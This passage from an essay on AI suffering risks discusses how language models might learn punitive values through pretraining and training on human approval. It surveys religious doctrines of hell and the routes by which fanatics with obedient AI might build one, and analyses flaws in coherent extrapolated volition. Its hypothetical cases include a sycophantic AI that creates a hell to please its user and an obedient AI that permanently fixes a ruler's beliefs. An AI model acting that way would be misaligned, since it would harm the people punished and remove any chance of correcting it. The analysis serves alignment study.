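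The question about the share of humanity may also have inflated the answers. A respondent thinking of ten thousand war criminals would need to answer about 0.0001%, which is hard to select on a slider from 0% to 100%. Some who chose 1% may have meant only "very few". Others may have wanted hell to exist as a deterrent rather than as retribution. The researchers suspect that many people read the questions quickly and answered to express disapproval of evil.

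Expressing disapproval takes a respondent little effort, whereas building a system of endless punishment today would require money, helpers and a willingness to watch the results. The essay points out that advanced AI could make the two more alike, because if an AI asked people what they wanted and then carried it out, a hasty answer could have the same effect as a considered decision. This would happen only if the AI acted on answers without checking them and one person's answer counted for more than everyone else's. The percentages are unreliable, but they make it hard to claim that almost nobody finds the idea of eternal punishment attractive.

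### How an AI could learn to punish

An AI could acquire punitive values even if nobody told it to punish people. Language models first learn by predicting vast amounts of human writing, including court judgments, revenge stories and angry comments about crimes. People who write that a murderer should rot in prison forever know that he will die within a few decades, so they rarely state a limit. An AI that adopted the wish without the limit they took for granted might take "forever" literally. Human writing also contains a great deal about mercy, rehabilitation and the abolition of cruel punishments, so an AI could equally learn to oppose endless punishment.

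Training on human approval could then favour one attitude over the other. Suppose raters compare two answers about what should happen to a notorious killer, and 60% prefer the harsher one. Under the usual formula, a reward model trained on such comparisons would score the harsher answer about 0.4 points higher. A language model trained only to get the highest score would give the harsher answer every time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it. Developers can reduce this effect by penalising a model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, or by telling raters to mark down cruelty.

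Training on human approval can also make a model sycophantic, meaning it tells people what they want to hear. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites evidence that raters reward agreement with their own beliefs. A sycophantic model could encourage a user's wish for endless punishment without sharing it. For it to punish people on its own initiative, training would have to turn this habit of agreeing into a lasting goal.

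*Outraged AI* (2025), a study from Tsinghua University, compared 4,068 simulated participants, each played by a language model, with 1,159 adults over 796,100 decisions. Participants saw how one person treated another and could pay to punish the person responsible. Like people, the models reported stronger negative emotions and punished more when the treatment was unfair. Emotion sometimes influenced the models' decisions more strongly than it influenced people's. Just asking the models to report their emotions made them punish more, which shows that a small change in the instructions can make a model more punitive. The reports do not establish that a model feels anything.

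The older models GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were less sensitive to the cost of punishing than people were. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, were more sensitive to it and behaved more like people. This is mildly reassuring, because cost helps restrain human punishers. But developers have since released much more capable models, and paying to penalise unfairness in an experiment is very different from wanting someone to suffer indefinitely.

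Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gives a reason to doubt that models just copy human moral attitudes. He tested models from most major developers using moral foundations theory, psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of the concerns behind people's moral judgements. The models differed from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. If the same is true of judgements about punishment, future models could be harsher or more merciful than the public. So even if a fifth of a population would create a hell, it doesn't follow that a model trained on that population's writing has a one-in-five chance of wanting to do the same.

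## Religious ideas of hell and the thought of building one

Retributivists who believe punishment should be proportional to the wrong must accept that every punishment eventually ends. The best-known exception is the doctrine of hell, which is found in the two largest religions, Christianity and Islam, with more than four billion followers together. If religious values shaped a powerful AI, or the people it obeyed, this doctrine might give them a reason to punish someone forever.

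### The traditional doctrine

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell*, the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig breaks the traditional Christian doctrine into four claims:

1. *Punishment*: hell exists to punish people whose lives on earth deserve it.
2. *No escape*: nobody who has gone there can ever get out.
3. *Anti-universalism*: some people will go there.
4. *Eternal existence*: the people there remain conscious forever.

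Many Muslims have held a similar doctrine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* cites verses of the Qur'an that call hell "a prison-house" where unjust unbelievers will stay forever, alongside Jesus's warning of "eternal punishment" in the Gospel of Matthew. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a count that found at least 92 significant passages about hell in the Qur'an and 62 about paradise. Some texts in both religions suggest that most people will go to hell.

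Kvanvig's claims don't specify what hell is like. Augustine, the bishop whose account shaped Western Christianity from the fifth century on, took the Bible's lake of fire literally and thought that God would keep the damned alive in it by a miracle. Other traditional believers object that this makes God a sadist. They read the fire and darkness as images of despair at being separated from God forever. On their reading, nobody could build a hell, because even a machine that imitated a prison could not cut anyone off from God.

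### What other believers hold

Each of the main alternatives rejects one of the four claims.

| View | Claim it rejects | What happens to the damned |
|---|---|---|
| Annihilationism | Eternal existence | They cease to exist, perhaps after a period of punishment |
| Second-chance views | No escape | They can leave if they repent |
| Universalism | Anti-universalism | Everyone reaches heaven, some perhaps after a temporary hell |
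| The choice view | Punishment | They live apart from God because they have chosen to |

A ruler who copied any of these hells would not punish anyone endlessly against their will. An annihilationist's hell ends in death, and in the others people are either released or stay because they prefer to. The writer C. S. Lewis, who held the choice view, thought that "the doors of hell are locked on the inside". The philosopher Eleonore Stump has suggested that God might make the damned as comfortable as possible and limit the harm they do to one another.

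Annihilationists usually regard their view as the milder one, but Kvanvig doubts that it is. He points out that people ordinarily consider execution a harsher punishment than life imprisonment, and that the four claims do not specify how miserable hell is. Ceasing to exist looks clearly kinder only if one adds vivid descriptions of hell, such as Dante's. Beccaria and Mill disagreed over the same comparison between execution and life imprisonment.

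Jacoby (2013) finds in *No Exit* that ancient Judaism and early Christianity included beliefs in endless torment, annihilation and universal salvation, though endless torment became the official position of most churches. A church council condemned universal salvation in 553. The philosopher Thomas Talbott notes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, that this committed the church to a permanent division between the saved and the lost, but not to endless conscious torment. The theologian Brown writes in *Hell* that Christ's descent into hell became the main image of the resurrection in the Orthodox East, a symbol of people being set free.

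Universalism has spread among theologians since the middle of the twentieth century. *Opiate of the Theologians*, a hostile essay in First Things, traces its revival to the Swiss theologian Karl Barth and complains that younger writers now insist that God must save everyone. The essay argues that universalists disregard too much of the Bible, including Jesus's remark that few people find the way to life, and put human solidarity in the place of God. Even if that is right, the complaint shows that theologians no longer generally agree on the traditional doctrine of hell.

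Islam has a similar range of views. Sufism, its mystical tradition, emphasises God's mercy over retribution. In the fourteenth century the jurist Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn al-Qayyim set out arguments that the fire of hell would eventually end. Buddhism and Hinduism also have hells, but people stay in them only until they have worked off their bad karma. Their suffering is a natural consequence of what they did, not a penalty chosen by a judge.

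### The argument from an infinite offence

Defenders of endless punishment have to explain how a short human life could deserve it. Anselm, archbishop of Canterbury at the end of the eleventh century, gave the classic answer, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every wrong is an offence against God.
2. God is infinitely great, so any offence against God is infinitely serious.
3. A just punishment is proportional to the seriousness of the offence.
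4. No finite amount of suffering is proportional to an infinite offence, so the punishment must never end.

Anselm imagined God forbidding someone to look in a certain direction. He thought looking would be a sin too grave ever to repay, even if the person believed it would save the whole of creation. According to *Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of*, the eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards argued instead that people have an infinite obligation to love and honour God, so failing to meet it merits infinite consequences.

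Neither man rejected proportionality. Their arguments simply make the deserved hardship infinite, and the sentence with it.

Critics ask how a thief who never thinks about God could offend God. Kvanvig gives the usual reply, that a vandal can wrong the Rockefellers without knowing they own the building, and that anyone who harms a small child also wrongs its parents. Parents stop being wronged in this way as their children become independent. But if God keeps everything in existence from moment to moment, people never become independent of God.

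Kvanvig objects to a later step in the argument. Even if every wrong is infinitely bad, it does not follow that every wrongdoer deserves infinite punishment, because what someone deserves also depends on what they knew and intended. For example, a driver who kills someone in an unavoidable accident may deserve no punishment, even though killing a person is among the worst things anyone can do.

Talbott adds objections that retributivists themselves have raised. Theologians in Augustine's tradition often say that Adam's sin was especially serious because he knew God so well. If so, the sins of people who know less must be less serious, and a sin's seriousness cannot depend only on God's greatness. The argument also makes it hard to grade crimes. If the smallest offence already costs someone all happiness forever, a judge can punish a worse one more severely only by adding suffering. Talbott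 compares this to a king who executes both jaywalkers and murderers but uses gentler methods on the jaywalkers. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams asked how a finite being, acting in ignorance and confusion, could deserve an infinite penalty at all.

Endless punishment brings little benefit. *The Evolution of Retribution* goes through the usual benefits of punishment, such as deterring others, reforming the offender and preventing blood feuds. Hell cannot reform or reconcile anyone if nobody can leave it, and two million years would deter as well as eternity. Endless punishment therefore makes sense only to a retributivist. The main evidence for retributivism is that many people feel it is right, and the essay offers an evolutionary explanation of that feeling. People known for retaliating, even at a loss to themselves, were less likely to be attacked and so may have left more descendants.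 If the feeling spread because retaliation was useful, it is poor evidence that punishment is good apart from its uses.

This weakens the case for retribution but doesn't refute it. Parental love also evolved because of its effects, yet few people conclude that it has no value in itself. A believer can also say that the doctrine rests on revelation, not on feelings about punishment.

Even if Anselm's argument were sound, it would not justify a hell built by people. The argument treats offences as infinite only because they are against God, so the debt is owed to God. A ruler or an AI that tried to collect it would need a further reason to think that God had authorised it to do so.

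### Three routes from belief to construction

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* acknowledges this difficulty, granting that Christianity and Islam both hold that God alone created hell and reserves its judgments for himself. It says that no serious theologian is known to have urged people to build a technological hell, and that most would probably call the idea blasphemous. Its concern is with confused believers and with people who use religion to excuse a wish to hurt others. It suggests three ways such a person, or an AI serving one, might arrive at the idea.

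The first is a wish to make scripture come true. Believers have often tried to help fulfill prophecies. Some Christian Zionists support Israeli expansion because they expect it to bring on the end times, and the Islamic State fought hard for the Syrian town of Dabiq because a saying attributed to Muhammad names it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. A fanatic with an obedient superintelligence could try to create the paradise and hell that scripture describes, and see this as an act of faith.

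The precedents support only part of this. People fight battles and settle land, so a believer can see a role for himself in prophecies about those events. But in both religions, hell follows a resurrection and a judgment that only God can carry out. Someone trying to build hell would have to raise the dead, or include only the living, and then decide who was damned, which would conspicuously depart from the text he was trying to fulfil.

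In the second route, a superintelligence creates a hell that nobody asked for. The researchers imagine an AI so sycophantic that it changes the world to fit its user's beliefs. If its user were a fanatic who preferred confirmation to truth, it might create a heaven and a hell and make them look like God's work, or even present itself as God. Some texts say that the blessed can see the damned, and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that this would add to their happiness. A user in an apparent paradise might therefore expect to see a hell, and the AI might create one to meet that expectation.

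How bad that would be depends on the AI's goal. If it only wanted its user to feel vindicated, a convincing illusion with no conscious prisoners would do just as well, much as Soares's puppets satisfy an AI that likes the look of people. It would need real victims only if it wanted the scripture to be literally true. But some of the texts leave judgment to God, and the AI could not make those true by taking God's place. This route therefore requires an AI that takes the passages on punishment literally while ignoring those on who may impose it. Training could produce an AI that inconsistent, but nothing about sycophancy makes it likely.

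The third route is an unusual interpretation of sacred books. People have read the same books in very different ways, and some group might decide that it had a duty to build a hell. New technology could also inspire new religions, or strange private beliefs in someone powerful. In *Surface Detail*, the novelist Iain M. Banks explored political, economic and religious reasons for building digital hells, and the researchers consider some of these reasons not completely implausible.

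This is the hardest of the three to rule out, because a single person in control of an intent-aligned AI would be enough, without agreement from other believers. It is also the vaguest. Almost any terrible project could follow from some reading of some text, so the fact that this one is possible is little evidence of how probable it is. It is a practical concern because one person might gain that much power with nobody able to object.

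### Is religion the cause?

The survey on eternal punishment gives little support to the idea that religion is the main driver. Mostly non-religious China was in the higher group, while mostly Muslim Pakistan, the survey's least reliable sample, was in the lower one. Also, only one of the three statements mentioned hell, and nearly as many respondents consistently endorsed the other two.

The more detailed results suggest that zeal matters more than faith. The wish to create a hell correlated at 0.34 with respondents' claims to do more for their religion than its other followers would. It correlated almost as strongly with two views that a devoted nationalist or party member could also hold: the claim to do more for one's group than other members would (0.30) and the belief that some people, texts or traditions are always right (0.32).

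Religion could still have an influence that the survey could not measure, because its questions presented every respondent with the idea of endless punishment and so did not show who would have thought of it unprompted. Christians and Muslims grow up with the idea, and a believer who wanted to punish enemies forever would already have a model for doing so. Tomasik, writing on the website Reducing Suffering, worries about what would happen if traditional beliefs about hell became more popular among the world's elites, though he expects such beliefs to decline in the long run as education spreads. He also recalls American progressives gloating online over the personal troubles of officials in the first Trump administration, and admits to occasionally having such feelings himself.

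One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, in which between 500,000 and a million people died with Western encouragement, as evidence that confident secular ideologies can be just as deadly. This is a fair point about killing, but the massacres were meant to eliminate opponents, and someone who only wants opponents gone has no reason to keep them alive. Another commenter draws a similar distinction, asking why a mere conqueror would want anyone to suffer forever. The wish for endless punishment seems to require hatred of people as evil, which religious and secular fanatics can share.

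### What religious values would forbid

Many religious teachings would count against building a hell, including some from the firmest defenders of the doctrine of hell. Edwards believed that God has always hated the damned, and that the saints in heaven will know it. But he taught that people on earth must love everyone, even the wicked, because nobody in this life can know whom God loves. Anyone who accepted this teaching and wanted to build a hell could not know whom to punish. The apostle Paul similarly told the Christians of Rome not to avenge themselves, since vengeance belongs to God.

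Religious law has also restrained ordinary punishment. *The Evolution of Retribution* quotes the economist Robert Frank's view that the biblical rule of an eye for an eye, though it sounds like a call for revenge, was meant to keep retaliation no larger than the original injury. Such a rule forbids one person from imposing an endless penalty on another.

Mercy and forgiveness can end even a deserved punishment. All but one of the Qur'an's 114 chapters open by invoking God as merciful. Even First Things' critic of universalism acknowledges that churches pray for the salvation of sinners who seem lost. George MacDonald, a Victorian novelist and preacher, denied that punishment could satisfy justice. "Suffering weighs nothing at all against sin", he wrote, because it does not repair the harm or heal the relationship. In his view, justice requires wrongdoers to repent, their victims and God to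 forgive them, and God to undo the damage. A parent may punish a child for the child's own good, but is always ready to take the child back. By that standard, a prison designed to make reconciliation impossible would defeat the purpose of justice.

These restraints protect people only if whoever holds power accepts them along with the doctrine of hell. The duty to love the wicked has kept centuries of believers in hell from thinking they should build one. An AI that learned religious values from human writing would find the threats and the restraints in the same books, and often in the same authors. If it learned from Edwards that the wicked deserve endless punishment, but not that people must love them in the meantime, it would be a near miss.

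## Whose values an AI would serve, and whether reflection would soften them

Near misses are failures of alignment. Some critics of alignment research are more afraid that it will succeed. They accept that a misaligned AI would probably kill everyone, but argue that anything worse requires an AI that serves somebody's wishes. Such an AI would take an interest in people, including those its controllers hate. The argument has four steps:

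1. Almost everyone has an outgroup, meaning people whose suffering they would welcome, excuse or ignore.
2. Whoever controls an aligned AI will therefore have one too.
3. Advanced technology, especially the copying of minds, would remove the physical limits that now bring cruelty to an end.
4. Value lock-in would prevent later generations from stopping it.

The critics conclude that nobody should develop alignment techniques, because the techniques would almost certainly end up in the wrong hands.

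The first step of the argument treats three different attitudes as one. A slave owner mostly wants labour, and neighbours who ignore slavery mostly want to avoid trouble. Neither would have a reason to maintain slavery once machines did the work better. Only people who welcome suffering for its own sake would still want victims, and they are much rarer. Opponents of the argument add that few ordinary people have ever become torturers, even when their society encouraged it. But the majority's indifference still matters, because people who don't care what happens to an outgroup won't stop a ruler who wants it to suffer.

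Another reply, probably correct, is that researchers capable of solving the technical problem are unlikely to be planning a hell for anyone. This offers little protection, because a government, an employer or a thief could take control of what they build. Others say that a properly aligned AI would by definition refuse to create such a future, whoever controlled it. This definition of alignment is stricter than intent alignment, which does not specify who the controller will be.

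Even if all four steps were sound, the conclusion would not follow. If alignment research stopped, companies would still train AI on human writing and human approval, which could produce AI with values close to human ones but not quite right, rather than AI indifferent to people. People also do not have to choose between a cruel controller and extinction, because they can divide control among many people, limit what any controller may order, or delay building such systems.

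### Fanatical and malevolent rulers

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes a narrower argument about fanatical or malevolent rulers. A single ruler or small movement with sole control of an intent-aligned AI could bring about terrible outcomes even if most people didn't want them, and value lock-in could make their decisions permanent. The AI could replace the guards, officials and successors whose fatigue, pity or disagreement now limits what a tyrant can do.

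Fanatical and malevolent rulers would be cruel for different reasons. A fanatic thinks the victims deserve it, perhaps because he believes that heretics serve the devil or that a minority caused a famine. If he learned the truth, he might lose his reason for hurting them. A sadist enjoys other people's pain and need not be mistaken about any fact, so more knowledge might change nothing. But the fanatic may be harder to inform, because he can regard doubt as a sin and refuse to listen.

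Most people would find it strange to prevent themselves from ever changing their minds, especially if they could consult a superintelligent adviser first. But someone afraid of losing his faith might order the AI to protect his beliefs against all future evidence, and an AI that only followed orders would do it.

### What people would want if they knew more

One well-known proposal tries to avoid both rule by one person and the freezing of present opinions. It is called *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligence built on it would do roughly what existing people would want if they:

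- knew everything the AI knew,
- could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and
- understood themselves perfectly and had more self-control.

The AI would act only where most people, improved in this way, would predictably agree. They would presumably agree that they did not want to be turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because they might never agree on the best ones.

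*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without getting him what he wants. Many cruel wishes also depend on a false belief. For example, someone who wants a neighbour punished for a theft would drop the wish on learning that the neighbour was innocent.

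Fred also wants to kill a man called Steve. He says this is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Extrapolation can thus remove wishes that Fred would disown, as well as wishes that rest on factual mistakes.

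One detail of this story makes it less reassuring. Fred's people believe in celestial beings of pure energy, and Fred hopes to become one and leave hatred behind. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred eventually recognises the belief as a myth, but that his wish to be free of hatred keeps growing. A cruel wish might likewise outlive the false belief that encouraged it. For example, a person could stop believing in God and still feel that a just world needs a hell.

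Yudkowsky did not expect everyone's extrapolated wishes to agree. He proposed weighing them by strength and clarity as well as number, so that a strong wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to do something. He was also optimistic because hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up.

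Hatreds cancel only if the hated people hate back and have a comparable say. If almost everybody despised the same small group, such as people who murder children, the hatreds would add up just as love does. Hatreds would also fail to cancel if the hated people had no vote.

Yudkowsky imagined a case where only 20% of people care about being good, even after extrapolation, while the other 80% are selfish. They would not vote for their own misery, but they might vote for a rule that lets anyone who owns computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would harm none of the voters, so it would pass. He called this a real possibility under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as he then understood it.

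He nevertheless refused to write a bill of rights into the system. He reasoned that one would advise terrorists who were building a superintelligence, and sincerely feared getting it wrong, not to write their own moral certainties into it, and he thought he should follow the same advice. If he listed ten inalienable rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. He did allow for a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI took effect and could approve or stop it but not change it.

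Arbital recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give a superintelligence a very complicated goal, and suggests that it might suit a project's second AI rather than its first. Most current alignment work aims more modestly to get models to carry out their users' tasks without causing disasters. CEV is still useful for thinking about punishment, because it separates the cruelty people would give up after reflection from the cruelty they would keep.

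### Would a dictator's reflection end well?

Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, asks whether Putin would still do terrible things with the world if he had everything he wanted, no longer needed to hold on to power, and could become wiser and learn any fact. Habryka thinks Putin probably would not. He claims that the traits people call evil do not make someone's considered values worse than a non-human's. He does not claim that all minds converge on the same values, and he expects most animals and current AI systems to end up with values very different from people's.

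Habryka argues that people exaggerate the wickedness of enemy leaders, and that someone who is bad in some ways need not be bad in all of them. Reaching the top of an authoritarian state takes mainly competence, he says, so leaders are not selected chiefly for cruelty. Much of what they do is needed to keep power, since they have to buy off allies and crush rivals whether or not they enjoy it. They also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty. Habryka guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, and is more than 90% confident that Putin's extrapolated values would not fill the universe with people to terrorise.

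He worries little about suffering as a by-product. A perfectly efficient process for making beef would grow fat and muscle without a cow that could feel anything, and he expects the ideal program for almost any purpose to lack the capacity to suffer. If such a program could suffer, a ruler who cared even slightly about suffering could design the suffering out. The same reasoning applies to subjects kept to admire a ruler or lose battles to him. The more precisely an AI designed them for that role, the less of a human mind it would need to give them.

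Critics answer that some people want the suffering itself. In the discussion below Habryka's post, one commenter argues that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others, not just being respected, and that many like having a group they can be cruel to. An unfeeling imitation might not satisfy them. The commenter thinks Putin controlling a superintelligence would be worse, on average, than extinction. Another suggests that a sadist values only the feeling of power, which an AI could supply without any victims, but adds that he would not bet the world on it. Habryka is sceptical, because by the same logic every human wish would be a wish for a pleasant feeling.

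They also disagree about religious zealots. Habryka expects almost everyone with an intact mind to prefer true beliefs to false ones, so a wish for hell that depended on a false doctrine would disappear. He concedes that some people organise their whole way of thinking around a belief, but doubts that they could hold on to power in a competitive world. His critics reply that the wish for hell may have become a person's idea of justice, independent of any doctrine. One adds that a person whose every wish an AI carries out has in effect become a god. If he always believed that God would send people to hell, he could decide to send them there himself instead of concluding that hell was a mistake.

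Another objection is that the result of reflection may depend on the order in which a person changes. If Hitler could gain unlimited knowledge and complete control over his own mind, he might learn economics and history first, find out that Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, and lose the basis for his hatred. But if he gained control over his mind first, he might notice that learning could change him, and fix the hatred in place before he learned anything. A defender of CEV can say that a proper extrapolation considers every order and acts only on what the results have in common. That answer works for a calculation inside a machine, but a real dictator goes through the changes in only one order, and nobody can make him learn history first.

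Habryka's conclusion, even if correct, therefore gives limited protection against an actual ruler. He distinguishes between a Putin who is free to do whatever he really wants and Putin as he is now, but with more power. An AI that simply obeys orders would at first give more power to the ruler as he is now. Whether he ever came to act on what he really wants would depend on him feeling secure, becoming curious and choosing to reflect, and on what he had already made irreversible by then.

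Nobody has good data on how many people would remain cruel after reflection. Guesses range from about 1%, for those with more sadism than empathy, to somewhere between 5% and 50%. Some expect the proportion to be higher among the powerful, because willingness to hurt others gives a person more ways to gain power. Others point out that being willing to hurt people to win is different from wanting to hurt them, and that enjoying cruelty could be a handicap because it drives away allies.

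### The share of resources that enemies would receive

The objection Habryka takes most seriously is that some rulers might want to punish their enemies forever. He grants that this would be bad, but argues that it would not outweigh the good elsewhere. A ruler could keep thousands of enemies miserable on the old Earth for eternity while the rest of the universe flourished. For the suffering to outweigh the happiness, the ruler would have to create vast numbers of new victims, such as trillions of copies of one enemy. Habryka thinks that would take a very unusual combination of hatred and philosophy.

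Habryka's critics doubt that people who hate are so calculating. Someone obsessed with Bob might want more and more copies of him without having any theory of personal identity, and an internet troll might make them because it was the most outrageous thing anyone could do. The critics also question whether the rest of the universe would flourish. A selfish dictator might store nearly all its resources to prolong his own life, and maintain only a small court in which everyone lived at his mercy. The amounts of good and terror would then be similar. Habryka replies that most people want children, and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe with life.

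This disagreement matters a great deal for the total value of the future, but much less for Bob, whose fate both sides accept as possible. Greenblatt estimated that keeping all of humanity alive as uploads might take about a trillionth of an AI's eventual resources, so punishing a few thousand people would take a far smaller share. A future could therefore be as good as Habryka hopes and still contain some lives worse than death.

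Most people, however, would not be in Bob's position. If a ruler who had taken over the world wanted to punish 1,000 personal enemies out of eight billion people, the average person's chance of being among them would be one in eight million. If he thought that 1% of humanity deserved punishment, the chance would be one in a hundred. The danger to an individual therefore depends mainly on how broadly the ruler defines his enemies. Fanaticism is a greater threat than vindictiveness to someone the ruler has never met, because a fanatic may condemn a whole category of people, while a vindictive dictator usually targets particular individuals.

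### How a wish to harm could buy influence

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) shows how one method of giving everyone a say could make things worse, even though people who want to punish the rest of humanity are a minority. In this version of CEV, which takes its procedure from an idea of Bostrom's, each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain and then vote on what the AI should do. While they bargain, they must assume that a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning. The lottery never takes place, but the assumption is meant to make a majority take minorities seriously.

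Suppose there are 100 delegates. Ninety-nine of them want ordinary good futures, each of which is worth 100 to every one of the 99. The last delegate represents a fanatic who wants everyone else punished, which would be worth −10,000 to each of them. If they reach no agreement, each of the 99 expects:

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = 99 − 100 = −1

Everyone else should accept a deal worth nothing to them, because it is better than −1. The fanatic, who has one vote in a hundred, could demand that the AI use all the world's resources for his purposes, in return for leaving the others neither better nor worse off than if they had nothing. He would agree to this deal if he preferred it to a one-in-a-hundred chance of punishing them all.

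His bargaining power comes entirely from wanting to hurt people. If he had wanted a future that was merely useless to the others, with a value of 0, the lottery would have been worth 99 to each of them, and they would have rejected any deal worth less. More generally, if good futures are worth G, the punishment is worth −H, and fanatics make up a share p of the delegates, the lottery is worth less than nothing to the others when:

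p > G ÷ (G + H)

With the numbers above, the threshold is 100 ÷ 10,100, or just under 1%. A worse punishment lowers it, and if the punishment were worth −1,000,000, one fanatic in 10,000 people would be enough.

The outcome can also be much worse than nothing. If the punishment is worth −20,000, the lottery is worth 99 − 200 = −101, so the other delegates should accept a guaranteed punishment worth −100 to avoid it. The fanatic would agree if he preferred a guaranteed lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest one. Cederborg points out that the lesser punishment could itself be terrible, because the only limit on it is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse. This could happen even if the delegates represented their people faithfully and the AI worked as designed.

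The parliament lets a group concentrate its limited influence on the issue it cares about most, which was meant to protect the vulnerable. Arbital gives the example of animal-rights activists, who care intensely about something that most people care about only slightly. A small group of them could stop everyone else from hurting animals. But the procedure by itself does not distinguish between an intense desire to prevent suffering and an intense desire to cause it, so it also helps fanatics who want others to suffer.

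Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note added to the Arbital article in 2023. He gave the example of 1% of people wanting a hell for everyone else, with hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and agreed that this was more than enough reason not to bargain from a lottery. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that people probably should not try to implement it anyway.

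In the survey on eternal punishment, the share of people who consistently endorsed it was above the threshold of about 1%. But the survey recorded quick answers, whereas the delegates represent what people would want after full reflection, and nobody knows how many would still want eternal punishment then. The example also assumes that different people's gains and losses can be compared on a single scale. In a review below Cederborg's post, a reader doubts that a real superintelligence would ever have goals this tidy. The bargaining problem is a flaw in a proposal that nobody has built, so it is not a forecast of what an AI will do. The flaw went unnoticed for more than a decade in one of the best-known proposals for what an AI should want, so Cederborg concludes that other proposals may have similar hidden flaws.

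### A veto over what others want done to you

Cederborg proposes that the AI instead ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of the AI considering it. In the example, the AI would disregard the fanatic's wish to punish the other 99. If the best future he could still ask for was worth 0 to them, the lottery would be worth 99, and they would have no reason to give in to him.

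The rule would block retribution but still let the AI protect people from criminals. A murderer could refuse to let the AI consider other people's wish to see him suffer, but not their wish to be safe from him, because that is a preference about themselves. Their wish for safety could justify keeping him away from victims, but not making him miserable.

The exception for concern about well-being is harder to defend. An inquisitor may believe that harsh treatment will save a heretic's soul, and an AI that locked people up so that they lived longer would also be acting out of a kind of concern for them. A stricter rule would require the person's approval in these cases too, but then nobody could act for infants or for people too ill to decide. The rule also protects only the people whose wishes the AI is combining, so it would not cover new digital minds unless someone extended it to them.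 Those minds are the victims in Yudkowsky's example of a selfish majority. Cederborg presents personal control of this kind as necessary but not sufficient for a safe design.

Cederborg also makes a much broader claim, that any AI which does what a group wants endangers each member, because billions of other people will always outvote her on what happens to her. The worked example does not establish such a broad claim, because it depends on the lottery. Under plain majority rule, the 99 would defeat the fanatic. But as Cederborg notes, majority rule would also let 51 delegates do whatever they liked to the other 49. Both cases support ruling out some harms regardless of any vote, as constitutions try to do. In 2004, Yudkowsky was unwilling to do this in advance.

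Arbital describes another safeguard, a three-stage check. The AI first works out what everyone would want, and then whether the project's contributors would, on reflection, find that result too horrible to allow. If they would, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject this result too, the AI shuts down. The article defends the exclusion in the second stage by arguing that someone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others has no grounds to complain when others leave him out.

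That filter would catch a troll or a pure egoist more easily than a righteous fanatic, who may care deeply about everyone he considers innocent. The check also gives the final say to the contributors, so it is only as good as their considered values. The shutdown at the end is its most dependable part, because people can recognise a terrible future even if they know little about what an ideal one would contain.

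### If one value ruled alone

People rarely act on a single value. Yudkowsky argued that human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, so programmers who wrote down their ten favourite principles would leave out the rest. An AI following those ten might keep people safe but take away their liberty. The table covers the extreme case, showing what could happen to an individual if an AI followed only one kind of value and interpreted it in the worst plausible way.

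| Value that rules alone | Worst future for an individual | Restraint it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Survival first | Very long confinement, perhaps alone | It opposes killing, and any misery that shortens life |
| Pleasure first | The AI alters the person's brain to feel constant pleasure, leaving little of who they were | It has no reason to leave anyone in misery |
| Retributive | Punishment for an enormous or endless term | Punishment must fit the crime and spare the innocent |
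| Hierarchical | Permanent servitude or humiliation | Rulers owe protection to loyal subjects |
| Religious | Endless punishment for unbelief | Final judgment belongs to God, and people owe one another mercy |
| Liberal | Existence as a digital mind that counts as someone's private property | Nobody may harm a person without consent, if digital minds count as persons |
| Suffering-focused | The AI kills the person to prevent future suffering | It opposes keeping anyone in misery |

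At worst, an AI with pleasure-first or suffering-focused values would cause death or something close to it. It would not keep a person in misery unless it had misunderstood what pleasure or suffering is. An AI with survival-first or liberal values could allow misery through neglect, by giving no weight to how a confined person feels or by failing to recognise a victim as a person. Only retributive, hierarchical or religious values could make someone's suffering or humiliation part of the AI's goal.

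Those three also have the clearest internal limits, because people have lived under them for thousands of years and have had to argue about when punishment, authority and zeal go too far. The limits are often vaguer than the demands they restrain. "The guilty must suffer" is easy to state and learn, but deciding how much suffering is enough takes judgement.

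## How likely such outcomes are

The fifth premise is that an outcome worse than death is likely enough to matter. Many people who study AI risk think such an outcome is much less likely than either extinction or a good future, and some campaigners agree. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, an essay that urges activists to warn political leaders about suffering instead of extinction, concedes that suffering is the smaller risk. It recommends the change because leaders have grown used to hearing that everyone might die.

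### A small target

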